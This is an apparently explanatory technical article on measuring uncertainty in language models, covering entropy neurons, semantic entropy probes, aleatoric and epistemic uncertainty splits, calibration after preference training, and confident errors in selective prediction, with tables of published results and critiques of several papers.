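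The null-space mechanism predicts a small effect. The models always chose the top token, and shrinking every logit by the same factor cannot change which token is on top. Any changes in the answers must therefore come mostly from the neurons' small direct effects. When Tighidet and colleagues instead fixed the neurons near the top of their normal range, Llama-3-8B changed its outcome on 99.5% of the prompts. Llama's normalisation adds no constant, so pure rescaling could not have caused this. These neurons must have a considerable direct effect when they are very active. The tests recorded answers, not entropy, so it is still unclear how far these neurons regulate entropy in Llama-3-8B.

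*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after the further training that turns them into assistants, which is known to change their confidence. The entropy neurons stayed largely the same and had similar weights, so the paper concludes that they cannot explain the change in confidence. However, the comparison covers the neurons' weights, and the same neuron can raise entropy by a different amount if training changes how active it is.

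### Output entropy after a late adjustment

Two predictions with the same relative support for every token before the last layer can have different output entropies. In the first example above, the numbers that determine the logits were 7, 5 and 1 in both cases, but the entropy was 0.56 or 0.86 nats depending on one neuron. Output entropy therefore reflects more than how the earlier layers divided support among the possible next tokens.

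The adjustment is systematic. The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small responds to repetition, and its activity reduces the loss when the model is confidently wrong, so the neuron may make output entropy a better guide to how likely the model is to be wrong. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) classes this as calibration at the output and distinguishes it from the computation behind the confidence a model states in words. The model could derive that stated confidence from the token probabilities or from separate signals that are only correlated with them.

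Late adjustment also makes it harder to find out which component made a prediction uncertain. A common method multiplies each component's contribution by the unembedding matrix while holding the normalisation fixed, which leaves out most of an entropy neuron's effect. Baroni and colleagues found that the method is also inaccurate for attention heads in GPT-2 Small, where its estimates were off by about half the size of the true effects on average.

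Output entropy also depends on the text a model has already written. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, the Llama-3.1-70B base model continued passages of web text at several temperatures. Its output entropy fell during the low-temperature continuations and rose during the high-temperature ones. Low-temperature text contains few surprising tokens and often becomes repetitive, either of which could make the next token easier to predict.

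### Semantic entropy probes

Sampling ten answers and grouping them by meaning is expensive. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, trained probes to predict the semantic entropy from the model's hidden states (its residual-stream vectors) during a single answer. Training takes four steps:

1. Have the model answer each question by always choosing the top token, and record the hidden states at every layer.
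2. Sample ten more answers at temperature 1 and compute their semantic entropy.
3. Label the question "high" or "low", using the threshold that makes the entropies within each group as similar as possible.
4. Train a logistic regression on the hidden states to predict the label.

For example, if four questions have semantic entropies of 0, 0.2, 1.4 and 1.8 nats, the threshold falls between 0.2 and 1.4. Labelling doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so any collection of questions can supply training data. After training, the probe needs no extra samples.

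Kossen and colleagues probed the last token of the question, before the model had generated anything, and the last token of the answer. They tested five models from the Llama, Mistral and Phi families on four question sets: TriviaQA, SQuAD, BioASQ and NQ Open. For short answers, probes at the end of the answer distinguished high from low semantic entropy with AUROCs between about 0.7 and 0.95, and later layers generally did better. For full-sentence answers, the best layers were more often in the middle. They suggest that the last layers are mainly used to predict the next token, which in a sentence often has little to do with the uncertain fact.

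Probes that read only the question did almost as well, so a system could decline a question before starting to answer it. But success at this position does not necessarily show that the model has failed to retrieve the answer, because some kinds of question produce more varied answers than others. BioASQ contains many yes-or-no questions, whose answers can have few different meanings. Kossen and colleagues think that recognising these questions explains the very high AUROCs for Llama-2-7B on that dataset, even in early layers.

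The probes also predicted whether an answer was wrong. Kossen and colleagues compared them with accuracy probes, which have the same form but train on labels for correct and incorrect answers. When the training and test questions came from the same set, the two kinds performed similarly, even though the first kind trains without those labels. The average difference in AUROC was less than 0.03 in all six combinations of model and answer length.

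On question sets that the probes had not trained on, semantic entropy probes did better than accuracy probes in all six combinations, by between 2.2 points (Llama-2-70B) and 10.5 points (Mistral-7B). (The paper's text describes training on one set and testing on the other three, but a figure caption describes the reverse.) Kossen and colleagues offer two explanations. Hidden states may predict semantic entropy more easily than correctness, because semantic entropy is a property of the model itself and correctness depends on outside facts. Accuracy probes may also learn shortcuts that stop working on new questions, such as recognising a subject on which the model does well.

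The probes were still less accurate than semantic entropy computed from ten samples. Like semantic entropy, they fail to detect mistakes that the model repeats in every sample.

Phillips, Wu and colleagues (2026) develop a related method in *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty*. They present it as a general framework for distilling uncertainty, which means training a lightweight predictor to reproduce an estimate that takes much more compute. They suggest that it could also work for complex outputs other than language.

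### What a probe can read and what the model uses

A probe can succeed by reading information that the model doesn't use. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers that are always equal, and later layers use only the first. A probe trained on the second would predict the model's behaviour perfectly, but changing the second number would not affect that behaviour.

It is just as easy to conclude wrongly that the model doesn't use a value. The fourth number in the entropy-neuron example changes every logit through the normalisation, but it looks unused because it has no effect on any logit through the unembedding matrix. To find out what the model uses, researchers have to change something inside the network and measure the effect, as Stolfo, Baroni, Tighidet and their colleagues all did for entropy neurons.

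Kossen and colleagues changed the input instead. They gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78%. Its average semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50 nats, or from about 6.3 effective meanings to 1.6. The probe's predictions of high entropy also fell, although it had not been trained on questions with passages. The probe therefore follows a real change in semantic entropy, but the experiment cannot show that the direction it reads caused the change. The probe might also have responded to the presence of a passage, which researchers could test by adding irrelevant passages of similar length.

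In *Semantic Entropy Neurons*, Han, Kossen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict semantic entropy, with a penalty on the sum of the absolute weights that forces most weights to zero. The few neurons with nonzero weights predicted semantic entropy as well as the full set did. Changing these neurons changed the semantic uncertainty of the model's answers, which is evidence that the model uses at least some of the information the probes rely on.

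There are two reasons to interpret this cautiously. When several neurons carry the same information, the penalty tends to keep one and drop the rest, so finding a small set of predictive neurons does not mean that only those neurons carry it. Large changes to almost any neurons can also make a model's answers inconsistent, which would raise semantic entropy. The most informative comparison is therefore with equally large changes to other neurons. A change that makes answers more consistent without making them worse would be especially convincing.

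Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, similarly found that a few neurons, sometimes only one, indicated that a question was ambiguous while the model was still reading it. They could also use these neurons to control the model's behaviour. An ambiguous question can produce answers with different meanings even when the model knows the relevant facts, so a semantic entropy probe could sometimes be detecting ambiguity. Comparing the two sets of neurons would help to test this.

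### Do hidden states foresee other reasoning paths?

When a model reasons step by step, its final answer may depend on a token it samples partway through. *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) introduced a way to measure this by substituting likely alternatives at each token of a finished solution, having the model complete the text many times from each, and recording the final answers. Weighting these answers by the probabilities of the tokens that led to them gives the outcome distribution at that point. In GPT-3.5, a single token could raise the model's confidence in its final answer from low to high.

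The outcome distribution can be very different from the distribution over the next token. A model may give "thus" and "so" similar probabilities when every continuation leads to the same answer, or put nearly all its probability on one next token when different continuations still lead to different answers. Measuring the outcome distribution also requires generating millions of tokens for each solution analysed.

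In *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested whether hidden states could replace this sampling. They trained linear probes to predict the outcome distributions of Llama-3.2 3B on ten mathematics questions. They measured error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction. As a control, they trained the same kind of probe on the hidden states that a different model, Gemma-2 2B, produced when given Llama's text.

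| Prediction based on | Error |
|---|---|
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |
| The most common answer only | 0.85 |
| Gemma's hidden states | 0.19 |
| Llama's own hidden states | 0.11 |

Gemma has no access to Llama's internal state, so most of the improvement over the simple baselines is available from the text alone. Zur and colleagues attribute the remaining gap of 0.08 to information in Llama's hidden states about its own future choices. But Llama is also the larger model, so its hidden states might simply represent the text better. The test is also fairly easy, because the held-out tokens came from the same solutions as the training tokens, and neighbouring tokens often have nearly the same outcome distribution. Testing on new questions would show whether the probe had learned anything more general.

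In a second experiment, Zur and colleagues intervened on the hidden states, using four questions from three reasoning datasets. For each question, they collected 500 solutions that reached a chosen answer and 500 that did not, and subtracted the average hidden state of the second group from that of the first. Adding this difference to the hidden states while the model wrote steered it towards the chosen answer, and they measured success by how much more often it gave that answer.

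In one question, the model had to find the percentage profit or loss on a book sold for 25.75, given that selling it for 27.50 makes a 10% profit. The correct answer is a 3% profit, but the model concluded that there was a 3% loss. Steering towards the correct answer worked fairly well until the model wrote "loss" at token 114, then failed almost completely. The outcome distribution also changed abruptly at that token.

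Across the tokens of this solution, steering success correlated with the probability of the correct answer without steering (0.57, both on logarithmic scales). This supports the view that steering towards an answer works better while the model still has some chance of giving it. Zur and colleagues draw a slightly different conclusion, that models are easiest to steer when they are least certain. But the probability of one answer doesn't measure uncertainty, since a probability near 1 means that the model is almost certain.

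The steering vector pointed towards an answer, not along the direction the probes used to predict the outcome distribution. The experiment therefore shows that changing hidden states can change the outcome, but not whether the model uses the information about alternative paths that the probes detect. One could test this by moving the hidden states along the probes' direction, sampling again, and checking whether the final answers became more or less varied.

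## Whether high entropy shows that a model does not know

The inference from high entropy to missing knowledge rests on three premises:

1. The output distribution expresses the model's belief about the answer.
2. A model that lacks the knowledge spreads its belief over several answers.
3. Nothing else spreads it.

If all three premises hold, high entropy indicates that the model does not know. The second premise mainly determines how many gaps in knowledge can be detected from entropy, and it fails whenever a model confidently gives a wrong answer.

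### High entropy with nothing unknown

A model's output entropy can be high for reasons other than a lack of knowledge. A model that correctly gives heads and tails equal probability for a fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and learning more about coins would not lower it. A model asked to name a prime number can spread its probability over many right answers. A model that has learned the capitals of both the country of Georgia and the American state may divide its probability between Tbilisi and Atlanta when asked for the capital of Georgia.

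Semantic entropy removes only the variation that comes from phrasing. Suppose ten answers to the prime-number prompt are "7" four times, "Seven" twice and "13" four times. The entropy over strings is 1.05 nats, and grouping "7" with "Seven" reduces it to 0.67. All ten answers are correct, yet their semantic entropy is the same as that of a model that splits six to four between two cities when only one can be right. The entropy for the coin and capital-of-Georgia prompts also stays at 0.69 nats, because heads and tails differ in meaning, and so do Tbilisi and Atlanta.

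A follow-up question can sometimes separate these cases. If the model gives "true" a probability near one for both "7 is prime" and "13 is prime", the spread between 7 and 13 reflected a free choice. For Georgia, the model could ask whether the user means the country or the state.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

*Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Quantification* (Shaker and Hüllermeier, 2021) defines aleatoric uncertainty as uncertainty that comes from randomness in the outcome, as with a coin toss. Further learning cannot remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more information can reduce it. Anyone who infers from high entropy that a model does not know is treating all of the entropy as epistemic.

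Whether uncertainty about the ambiguous Georgia question is aleatoric or epistemic depends on what counts as more information. The model could learn which Georgia the user meant from one more sentence by the user, but not from more training. Researchers usually count such cases as aleatoric because the input does not determine the answer.

The entropy of a single predicted distribution cannot separate aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge. A 50/50 prediction of a coin toss has the same entropy as a 50/50 guess about a fact the model never learned. Shaker and Hüllermeier classify the uncertainty of a learner with only one set of probabilities as purely aleatoric, because such a learner treats those probabilities as exact.

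The usual remedy is to train several models on the same data from different random starting weights and compare their predictions. The total entropy then splits into two parts:

H(Y) = H(Y | Θ) + I(Y; Θ)

Here Y is the outcome and Θ is the choice of model. H(Y) is the entropy of the models' average distribution. The conditional entropy H(Y | Θ) is the average of the models' separate entropies and is used to measure aleatoric uncertainty. The mutual information I(Y; Θ) is H(Y) minus H(Y | Θ) and is used to measure epistemic uncertainty. It equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence from each model's distribution to the average distribution, so it measures how much the models disagree.

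| Model A | Model B | Total entropy | Conditional entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 80/20 | 20/80 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |

All three pairs have the same total entropy. The split attributes all of it to chance when both models give each outcome a probability of 50%, and all of it to missing knowledge when each model gives 100% to a different outcome, since at least one of them must be wrong.

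However, two models may also both assign 50/50 probabilities because neither was trained on the relevant fact. The split counts this shared uncertainty as aleatoric, so mutual information can be zero even when the models have not learned that fact.

### The critique by Wimmer and colleagues

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) list properties that measures of uncertainty should have and test the entropy split against them. They describe a learner's state as a belief about the true probability of each outcome. For a coin that may be biased, this belief is a distribution over the possible chances of heads, and an ensemble is a sample from that distribution. The table covers the case of two outcomes.

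| Property | Does the entropy split have it? |
|---|---|
| No measure is ever negative | Yes |
| Epistemic uncertainty is zero when the belief settles on one value | Yes |
| Total and epistemic uncertainty are largest when every value is equally plausible | Total entropy does; mutual information does not |
| Total and epistemic uncertainty rise when the belief spreads out around the same average | Mutual information does; total entropy stays the same |
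| Total and aleatoric uncertainty rise when the belief shifts towards even odds without changing shape | Total entropy does; conditional entropy does not always |
| Epistemic uncertainty stays the same when the belief shifts without changing shape | No |

Mutual information fails most seriously when the learner is completely ignorant. If every chance of heads from 0 to 1 is equally plausible, the total entropy is 0.69 nats, but mutual information accounts for only 0.19 nats of that. Mutual information reaches its maximum of 0.69 nats when the learner knows that the coin always lands on the same side but not which side, even though this learner knows more. Wimmer and colleagues conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance.

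The paper's claim that mutual information also violates the spreading-out property is wrong. Spreading a belief around the same average leaves the total entropy unchanged and lowers the conditional entropy, because entropy is a concave function. Mutual information is the difference between the two, so it must grow. For example, moving two models from chances of 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.8 raises it from 0.02 to 0.19 nats. Mutual information rises even in the paper's own example, which changes the average as well.

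The objection about shifts is correct, but the published example exaggerates the effect. Wimmer and colleagues compare a belief spread evenly between 0.3 and 0.7 with one spread evenly between 0.45 and 0.85, and report mutual information of 0.04 and 0.08 bits. The formula gives 0.039 and 0.043. The effect is larger near certainty. Two models that assign an outcome probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a mutual information of 0.02 nats, compared with 0.07 nats for two that assign 0.8 and 1.0. One could defend this difference, since a probability of 1.0 rules out an alternative to which the other model assigns 0.2.

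Wimmer and colleagues also question whether aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. Before any training, an ideal measure would put both total and epistemic uncertainty at their maximum. If the two share a scale and the parts must sum to the total, aleatoric uncertainty must then be zero, even if the outcome is random. The conditional entropy is also only an estimate of the true randomness. It depends on the learner's current beliefs and may be too high or too low.

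Their experiments with image classifiers showed similar problems. Estimates of aleatoric uncertainty should not fall simply because a model trains on more examples of the same kind, but in three of four cases they started high and fell as the training set grew. When the researchers shrank the images to as little as 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy collapsed, but estimated epistemic uncertainty mostly stayed low. Total uncertainty changed largely as expected, so the main weakness was in how the formula divided it into aleatoric and epistemic parts.

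### Replies and alternatives

*Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024) defends treating total uncertainty as the sum of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. It defines total uncertainty as the smallest average loss a learner can achieve given its current belief, and aleatoric uncertainty as the average loss that would remain if it learned the true probabilities. Epistemic uncertainty is the difference, so the two parts add up to the total by definition. For two outcomes, using logarithmic loss gives the same split as the entropy-based method.

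With squared error, the variance is split, and epistemic uncertainty is the variance of the models' probabilities, summed over the outcomes. This measure does not change when all the models' probabilities shift by the same amount, so models at 0.4 and 0.6 score 0.02, and so do models at 0.8 and 1.0. Complete ignorance still scores below the maximum, but Sale and colleagues call the requirement that it score the maximum controversial. On CIFAR-10 images, rejecting the most uncertain predictions improved accuracy by about the same amount with either measure.

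Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2024) redefine aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty*. They treat aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of whichever model makes the prediction, and do not claim that it matches the randomness in the world. Epistemic uncertainty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from that model's distribution to the true one. Since the true distribution is unknown, they combine three choices of predicting model with three ways to approximate the true distribution, which gives nine measures. Mutual information is one of the nine, with the average of all plausible models as the approximation.

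*Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty* (2023) argues against using the models' average prediction as a stand-in. If one model assigns probability 1 to heads and the other assigns probability 1 to tails, their average is 50/50, which neither model predicts. Comparing the models directly with each other avoids this problem, but the divergence between two such opposite predictions is infinite.

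Another alternative, described by Shaker and Hüllermeier, uses credal sets, which contain every plausible distribution without weighting them. One version takes the highest entropy in the set as total uncertainty, the lowest as aleatoric uncertainty, and the difference as epistemic uncertainty. For a coin, if the set includes every chance of heads from 0 to 1, these values are 0.69, 0 and 0.69 nats. If the set contains only a fair coin, they are 0.69, 0.69 and 0. This distinguishes complete ignorance from known randomness better than mutual information does, but someone has to decide which distributions belong in the set.

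### Why the split is hard to apply to one language model

Mutual information requires uncertainty about the model's parameters. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls it a fundamentally Bayesian quantity for this reason. A company that releases a language model releases one set of parameters, and training ten large models from scratch would cost about ten times as much. Researchers therefore vary something else:

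| What varies | What disagreement measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The sampled answer | Spread of one model's output distribution | Whether the spread comes from ignorance or from several right answers |
| Which neurons dropout switches off | Sensitivity to damage inside the network | Ignorance that all the altered networks share |
| The wording of the question | Sensitivity to phrasing | Ignorance that produces the same spread for every wording |

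Sampling repeatedly from one model does not recover the missing epistemic term. Because the samples all come from the same model, the ensemble definition classes all their entropy as aleatoric, even when the model lacks a fact that it could have learned. The label follows from how the entropy is calculated and does not show why the samples vary.

Dropout comes closer to an ensemble, because each random choice of neurons to switch off gives a different network. It approximates an ensemble less well if the model was trained without dropout, because the model never learned to work with neurons missing. Liu (2026) points out in *The Alignment Tax* that someone who can reach a finished model only through an online interface can use neither dropout nor an ensemble. With open models, researchers can instead make small random changes to the weights.

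Rewording the question works through any interface. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) splits the variance of a model's answers into variance between wordings and variance within each wording. Llama 2 Chat was more sensitive to wording than its base model. This sensitivity is not a measure of missing knowledge. A model that has never learned a date might give the same four guesses equal probability under every wording. The disagreement between wordings would then be zero, and all 1.39 nats of entropy would count as aleatoric.

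### Semantic Energy

Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, argue that semantic entropy captures only aleatoric uncertainty, and they propose a score for epistemic uncertainty. Their main example is a model that gives the same wrong answer in every sample, an error that semantic entropy misses. In some datasets, nearly half of the answers that the model gave in every sample were wrong.

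They trace the problem to the softmax. A model with little training on a subject may have low logits for every candidate, but the softmax still makes the probabilities add up to one. Their score uses the logits directly:

U = −(1/n) Σᵢ (1/Tᵢ) Σₜ z(xᵢₜ)

The outer sum covers the sampled answers in one group of equivalent meanings, n is the number of samples, Tᵢ is the length of answer i, and z(xᵢₜ) is the logit of its token at position t. A lower U means lower uncertainty. If five samples all agree and their tokens have an average logit of 20, U is −20. If only three of the five agree, with the same average logit, U for their group is −12. Five matching answers with an average logit of 15 have a U of −15, so the score can differ between two questions even when all the sampled answers to each question agree.

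Ma and colleagues tested the score on TriviaQA and on CSQA, a set of factual questions in Chinese. The table gives the AUROC for all questions and for those whose samples all had the same meaning.

| Model and question set | Semantic entropy, all | Semantic Energy, all | Semantic Energy, unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, CSQA | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
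| ERNIE-21B-A3B, CSQA | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

Semantic entropy gives the same value to every question with unanimous answers, so its AUROC on those questions is exactly 0.5. The paper's headline gain of 13 percentage points on them is therefore a gain over guessing, and does not show that logits do better than ordinary probabilities. Liu found that token entropy had an AUROC of about 0.60 on TruthfulQA questions with unanimous answers, although with a different model.

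Logits also lack the fixed scale that the argument needs. Adding the same number to every logit does not change the softmax output, so training cannot determine that number. Subtracting 30 from every logit in the example changes U from −20 to 10 for the five matching answers and from −12 to 6 for the group of three. The smaller group now looks more certain, although the model behaves exactly as before. If the added number varied between questions, it could also change the ranking of questions whose answers all match.

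Ma and colleagues concede part of this. They write that the training loss does not depend on the scale of the logits (strictly, it is unaffected only by adding the same constant to every logit) and that logits resemble energies only because of how the weights are initialised and regularised. Their derivation also assumes that a normalising sum over every possible next token in the real world is constant, which nobody can check. Logits may therefore contain some extra information about familiarity, but they are not the absolute measure of knowledge that the objection to entropy requires. A model could also give high logits to a falsehood that appeared often in its training data.

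### Later training and the output distribution

How a model was trained partly determines whether its output distribution expresses its belief. Base models learn only to predict text. If an answer is right 70% of the time in some situation the model can recognise, the model minimises its training loss by giving that answer a probability of 0.7.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extend this argument from tokens to meanings in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A model is calibrated over meanings if, for example, among questions where it gives its most common answer 70% of the time, that answer is right 70% of the time. They argue that if the model gave that answer too often, shifting probability away from it would reduce the loss, and training should already have made such an easy improvement. The argument requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how its answers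 will divide among meanings.

They sampled 50 answers per question in more than 650 combinations of model, question set and answer style. Nearly all the base models, including those with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated when they answered in a phrase or a sentence.

Calibration makes entropy more meaningful, but it doesn't show that entropy comes from ignorance. A model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated on fair coins, and its entropy comes from the randomness of the toss. Base models lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step about mathematics. On one set of school problems, their most common answer was nearly always right, but its share of all their answers was much lower than its accuracy, so high entropy made the models look more ignorant than they were.

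Training that turns a base model into an assistant usually makes it overconfident. In a series of models built on Mistral-7B, Nakkiran and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers, mostly preserved calibration. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better, left the models poorly calibrated.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains why the DPO objective has this effect. For a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training minimises

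−ln σ(β ln(r(y₁) / r(y₂)))

Here r is an answer's probability divided by its probability in the starting model, σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant. The objective fits the probability that people prefer one answer, not the probability that the answer is right. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equal probability and 70% of people prefer the first. With β = 0.1, a common setting, the loss is lowest when the first answer is about 4,800 times as probable as the second. The entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.002 nats, even though 30% of people prefer the second answer. Training usually stops well before this point, but it still shifts probability toward the first answer.

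In another series of models, Liu found that average token entropy fell from 1.18 nats in the base model to 1.06 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.78 after DPO. In Qwen3-14B, the share of TruthfulQA questions on which ten samples all agreed rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% in the assistant version. It was only 0.5% to 5.5% in assistant versions from other families, so the effect depends heavily on the training recipe. The measured share also depends on how one judges agreement. In a larger test, it was 40% when Liu compared the words in the answers and 79% when he compared their embeddings.

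*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared base and assistant versions of six models on MMLU. The average calibration error rose from 0.06 in the base models to 0.19 in the assistant versions, and to 0.22 when the prompt used the chat format. The assistant versions answered more questions correctly, even though their probabilities were less reliable.

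They also showed each assistant an answer and asked whether it was correct. The probability of "true" was on average 16 percentage points higher when the prompt presented the answer as the assistant's own than when it presented the same answer as the user's. This attribution is no evidence of whether the answer is right, so the probabilities reflect more than the assistant's belief in the answer.

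Later training also makes the start of a reply more predictable. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) found in *LLM Probability Concentration* that this training typically cut the effective number of next tokens by a factor of two to five, and from 12 to 1.2 at the start of some answers. Base models showed a similar drop when the researchers started the reply with a short phrase in an assistant's style, such as "Sure". That phrase contains no facts about the question, so much of the entropy it removed must have been uncertainty about what kind of text to write.

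Instruction tuning can improve calibration by another measure, the gap between the entropy of a model's generated text and its average surprise on human text. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) reports that tuning reduced this gap in most model families. Llama 3 was an exception, possibly because of a fault in how the experiment split text into tokens.

In a finished assistant, high entropy also indicates missing knowledge better on some questions than on others. In Liu's tests of a 14-billion-parameter model, token entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.72 on school mathematics but only 0.52 on TruthfulQA. Wrong answers had higher entropy than right ones in 12 of the 24 TruthfulQA categories and lower entropy in the other 12, about what one would expect if entropy were unrelated to error.

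## Wrong answers at low entropy, and thresholds that do not carry over

An alarm triggered by high entropy misses confident errors, which are wrong answers given at low entropy. They can have at least three causes:

- The training text may repeat a falsehood, such as a popular misconception, so often that the model gives it nearly all the probability.
- A model that never learned the answer may still settle on one guess, because preference training tends to concentrate probability on a single reply.
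- A model may answer a question wrongly under one prompt although it reliably answers it correctly under another.

Each of these can produce the same wrong answer in every sample, so repeated sampling from one prompt cannot distinguish them. Changing the prompt can reveal whether the model is able to give the right answer.

### Errors on questions the model can answer

Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for confident errors on questions a model can answer. They asked questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions in a plain format, sampled several answers to each, and kept those the model consistently got right. They then added a short preamble to these questions and asked them again. In one version, a child wants help with a school project. In the other, a student called Bob needs only a passing mark, and the text contains deliberate spelling mistakes.

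They measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by its lead over the second most probable token, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right from wrong answers in a sample with equal numbers of both. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain.

The model was not very certain when it made some of these errors. For the base version of Mistral-7B with the child's preamble, the threshold on the first token's probability was 0.5, and about 20% of errors exceeded it. When the top token has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is at least 0.69 nats. The assistant version gives stronger evidence of wrong answers at low entropy, because about 20% of its errors had a first-token probability of 0.9 or more.

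The same questions tended to produce confident errors under both preambles. Simhi and colleagues divided the number of questions that produced confident errors under both by the number that produced them under at least one. With certainty measured by first-token probability, this overlap was 18% to 36%, compared with 3% to 13% for randomly chosen errors, so confident errors are not just random slips. These percentages don't measure how often a model makes confident errors in ordinary use, because they are shares of errors that the preambles were meant to provoke.

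### Deciding when to answer

In selective prediction, a system answers a question only if a risk score, such as semantic entropy, is at or below a threshold. Its coverage is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. To meet a target risk, developers test the system on questions with known answers and choose the highest threshold that keeps the selective risk within the target.

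Confident errors limit how far a threshold can lower the error rate. Suppose 400 of 1,000 questions have a semantic entropy of zero, and the model gets 40 of them wrong. A threshold has to accept or reject all 400 together, so the strictest threshold that accepts any answers gives a selective risk of 10%. Raising it adds less certain answers, and if these are wrong more often, as is usual, no threshold can meet a target of 5%.

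*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of medical exam questions without the answer options. Many of Qwen3-4B's answers on TriviaQA, both right and wrong, had a semantic entropy of exactly zero. The paper shows this in a plot but does not count the wrong answers.

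They also trained a correctness probe, similar to the accuracy probes of Kossen and colleagues, on the model's hidden state just before it starts to answer. The probe's scores varied among Qwen's zero-entropy answers, and it often assigned a higher risk to the wrong ones. A second small classifier combined the probe's score with semantic entropy. The table gives the AUROC for semantic entropy, the probe and the combination, in that order.

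| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.884, 0.813, 0.863 | 0.737, 0.669, 0.702 | 0.688, 0.642, 0.666 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.844, 0.888, 0.910 | 0.717, 0.709, 0.722 | 0.648, 0.671, 0.681 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.752, 0.752, 0.785 | 0.777, 0.746, 0.761 | 0.701, 0.755, 0.789 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.823, 0.750, 0.796 | 0.811, 0.759, 0.791 | 0.772, 0.569, 0.628 |

Adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in only five of the twelve cases, three with Qwen and two with Gemma, and lowered it in every case with Llama and Ministral. Phillips and colleagues call the improvements consistent, which is closer to the truth for scores that take less compute. Adding the probe to the average surprise of an answer's tokens raised the AUROC in ten of the twelve cases, and adding it to a semantic entropy probe raised it in nine. Each test set had only about 150 questions,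 so many of the differences are within the margin of error.

Phillips and colleagues may have weakened the combination by the way they trained it. They trained the second classifier on the probe's scores for the same questions they had used to train the probe. The probe looks more accurate on those questions than on new ones, so the classifier may have given it too much weight. They acknowledge the overlap but expect only a mild bias.

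They also measured how far the selective risk on new questions was from the target, averaged over targets from 5% to 30%. For Gemma on TriviaQA, adding the probe to semantic entropy reduced this gap from 21.5 to 5.7 percentage points. For Qwen on TriviaQA, the gap grew from 4.5 to 7.7 points even though the AUROC improved, so a better ranking does not guarantee a more reliable threshold. For Ministral on BioASQ, the selective risk with the entropy scores stayed at 15% or higher unless the model declined nearly every question, and adding the probe lowered this minimum.

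Phillips and colleagues caution that they tested only short factual answers from small models, and that the probe needs labelled examples.

### Entropy at the token where the answer begins

*Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) examines the token at which a model commits to a particular answer. In 500 full-sentence answers from Qwen3.5-9B, average entropy peaked at this token whether the answer was right or wrong. The peak was higher for wrong answers, but the two groups overlapped heavily and the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055).

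The token with the highest entropy was also a poor guide to where the answer began. It was the commitment token in only 20% of answers, and was within one position of it in 32%. A spike in entropy therefore shows that the model had several possible next tokens, but it is weak evidence of an error.

Yeom and colleagues then measured how much probability the model gave to the right answer at the commitment token:

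P_mass = Σ p(v)

The sum covers every token v that could begin an accepted form of the right answer. In one example, the right answer is St Basil's Cathedral, and tokens such as "Saint" and "St" have a total probability of 0.50. None of them has more than 0.24, while "Mos" has 0.31, so "Mos" is the top token and the model answers wrongly.

They call a wrong answer a commitment failure if P_mass is at least 0.2. The table shows how common these failures were in assistant models on 3,000 short-answer questions. The last column counts only failures in which the first token could not begin the right answer.

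| Model | Accuracy | Commitment failures, share of errors | With a wrong first token, share of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 14.8% | 16% | 3.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8% | 33% | 8.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 44.7% | 47% | 10.2% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 8.3% | 16% | 2.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 29.4% | 32% | 6.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 36.4% | 41% | 6.0% |

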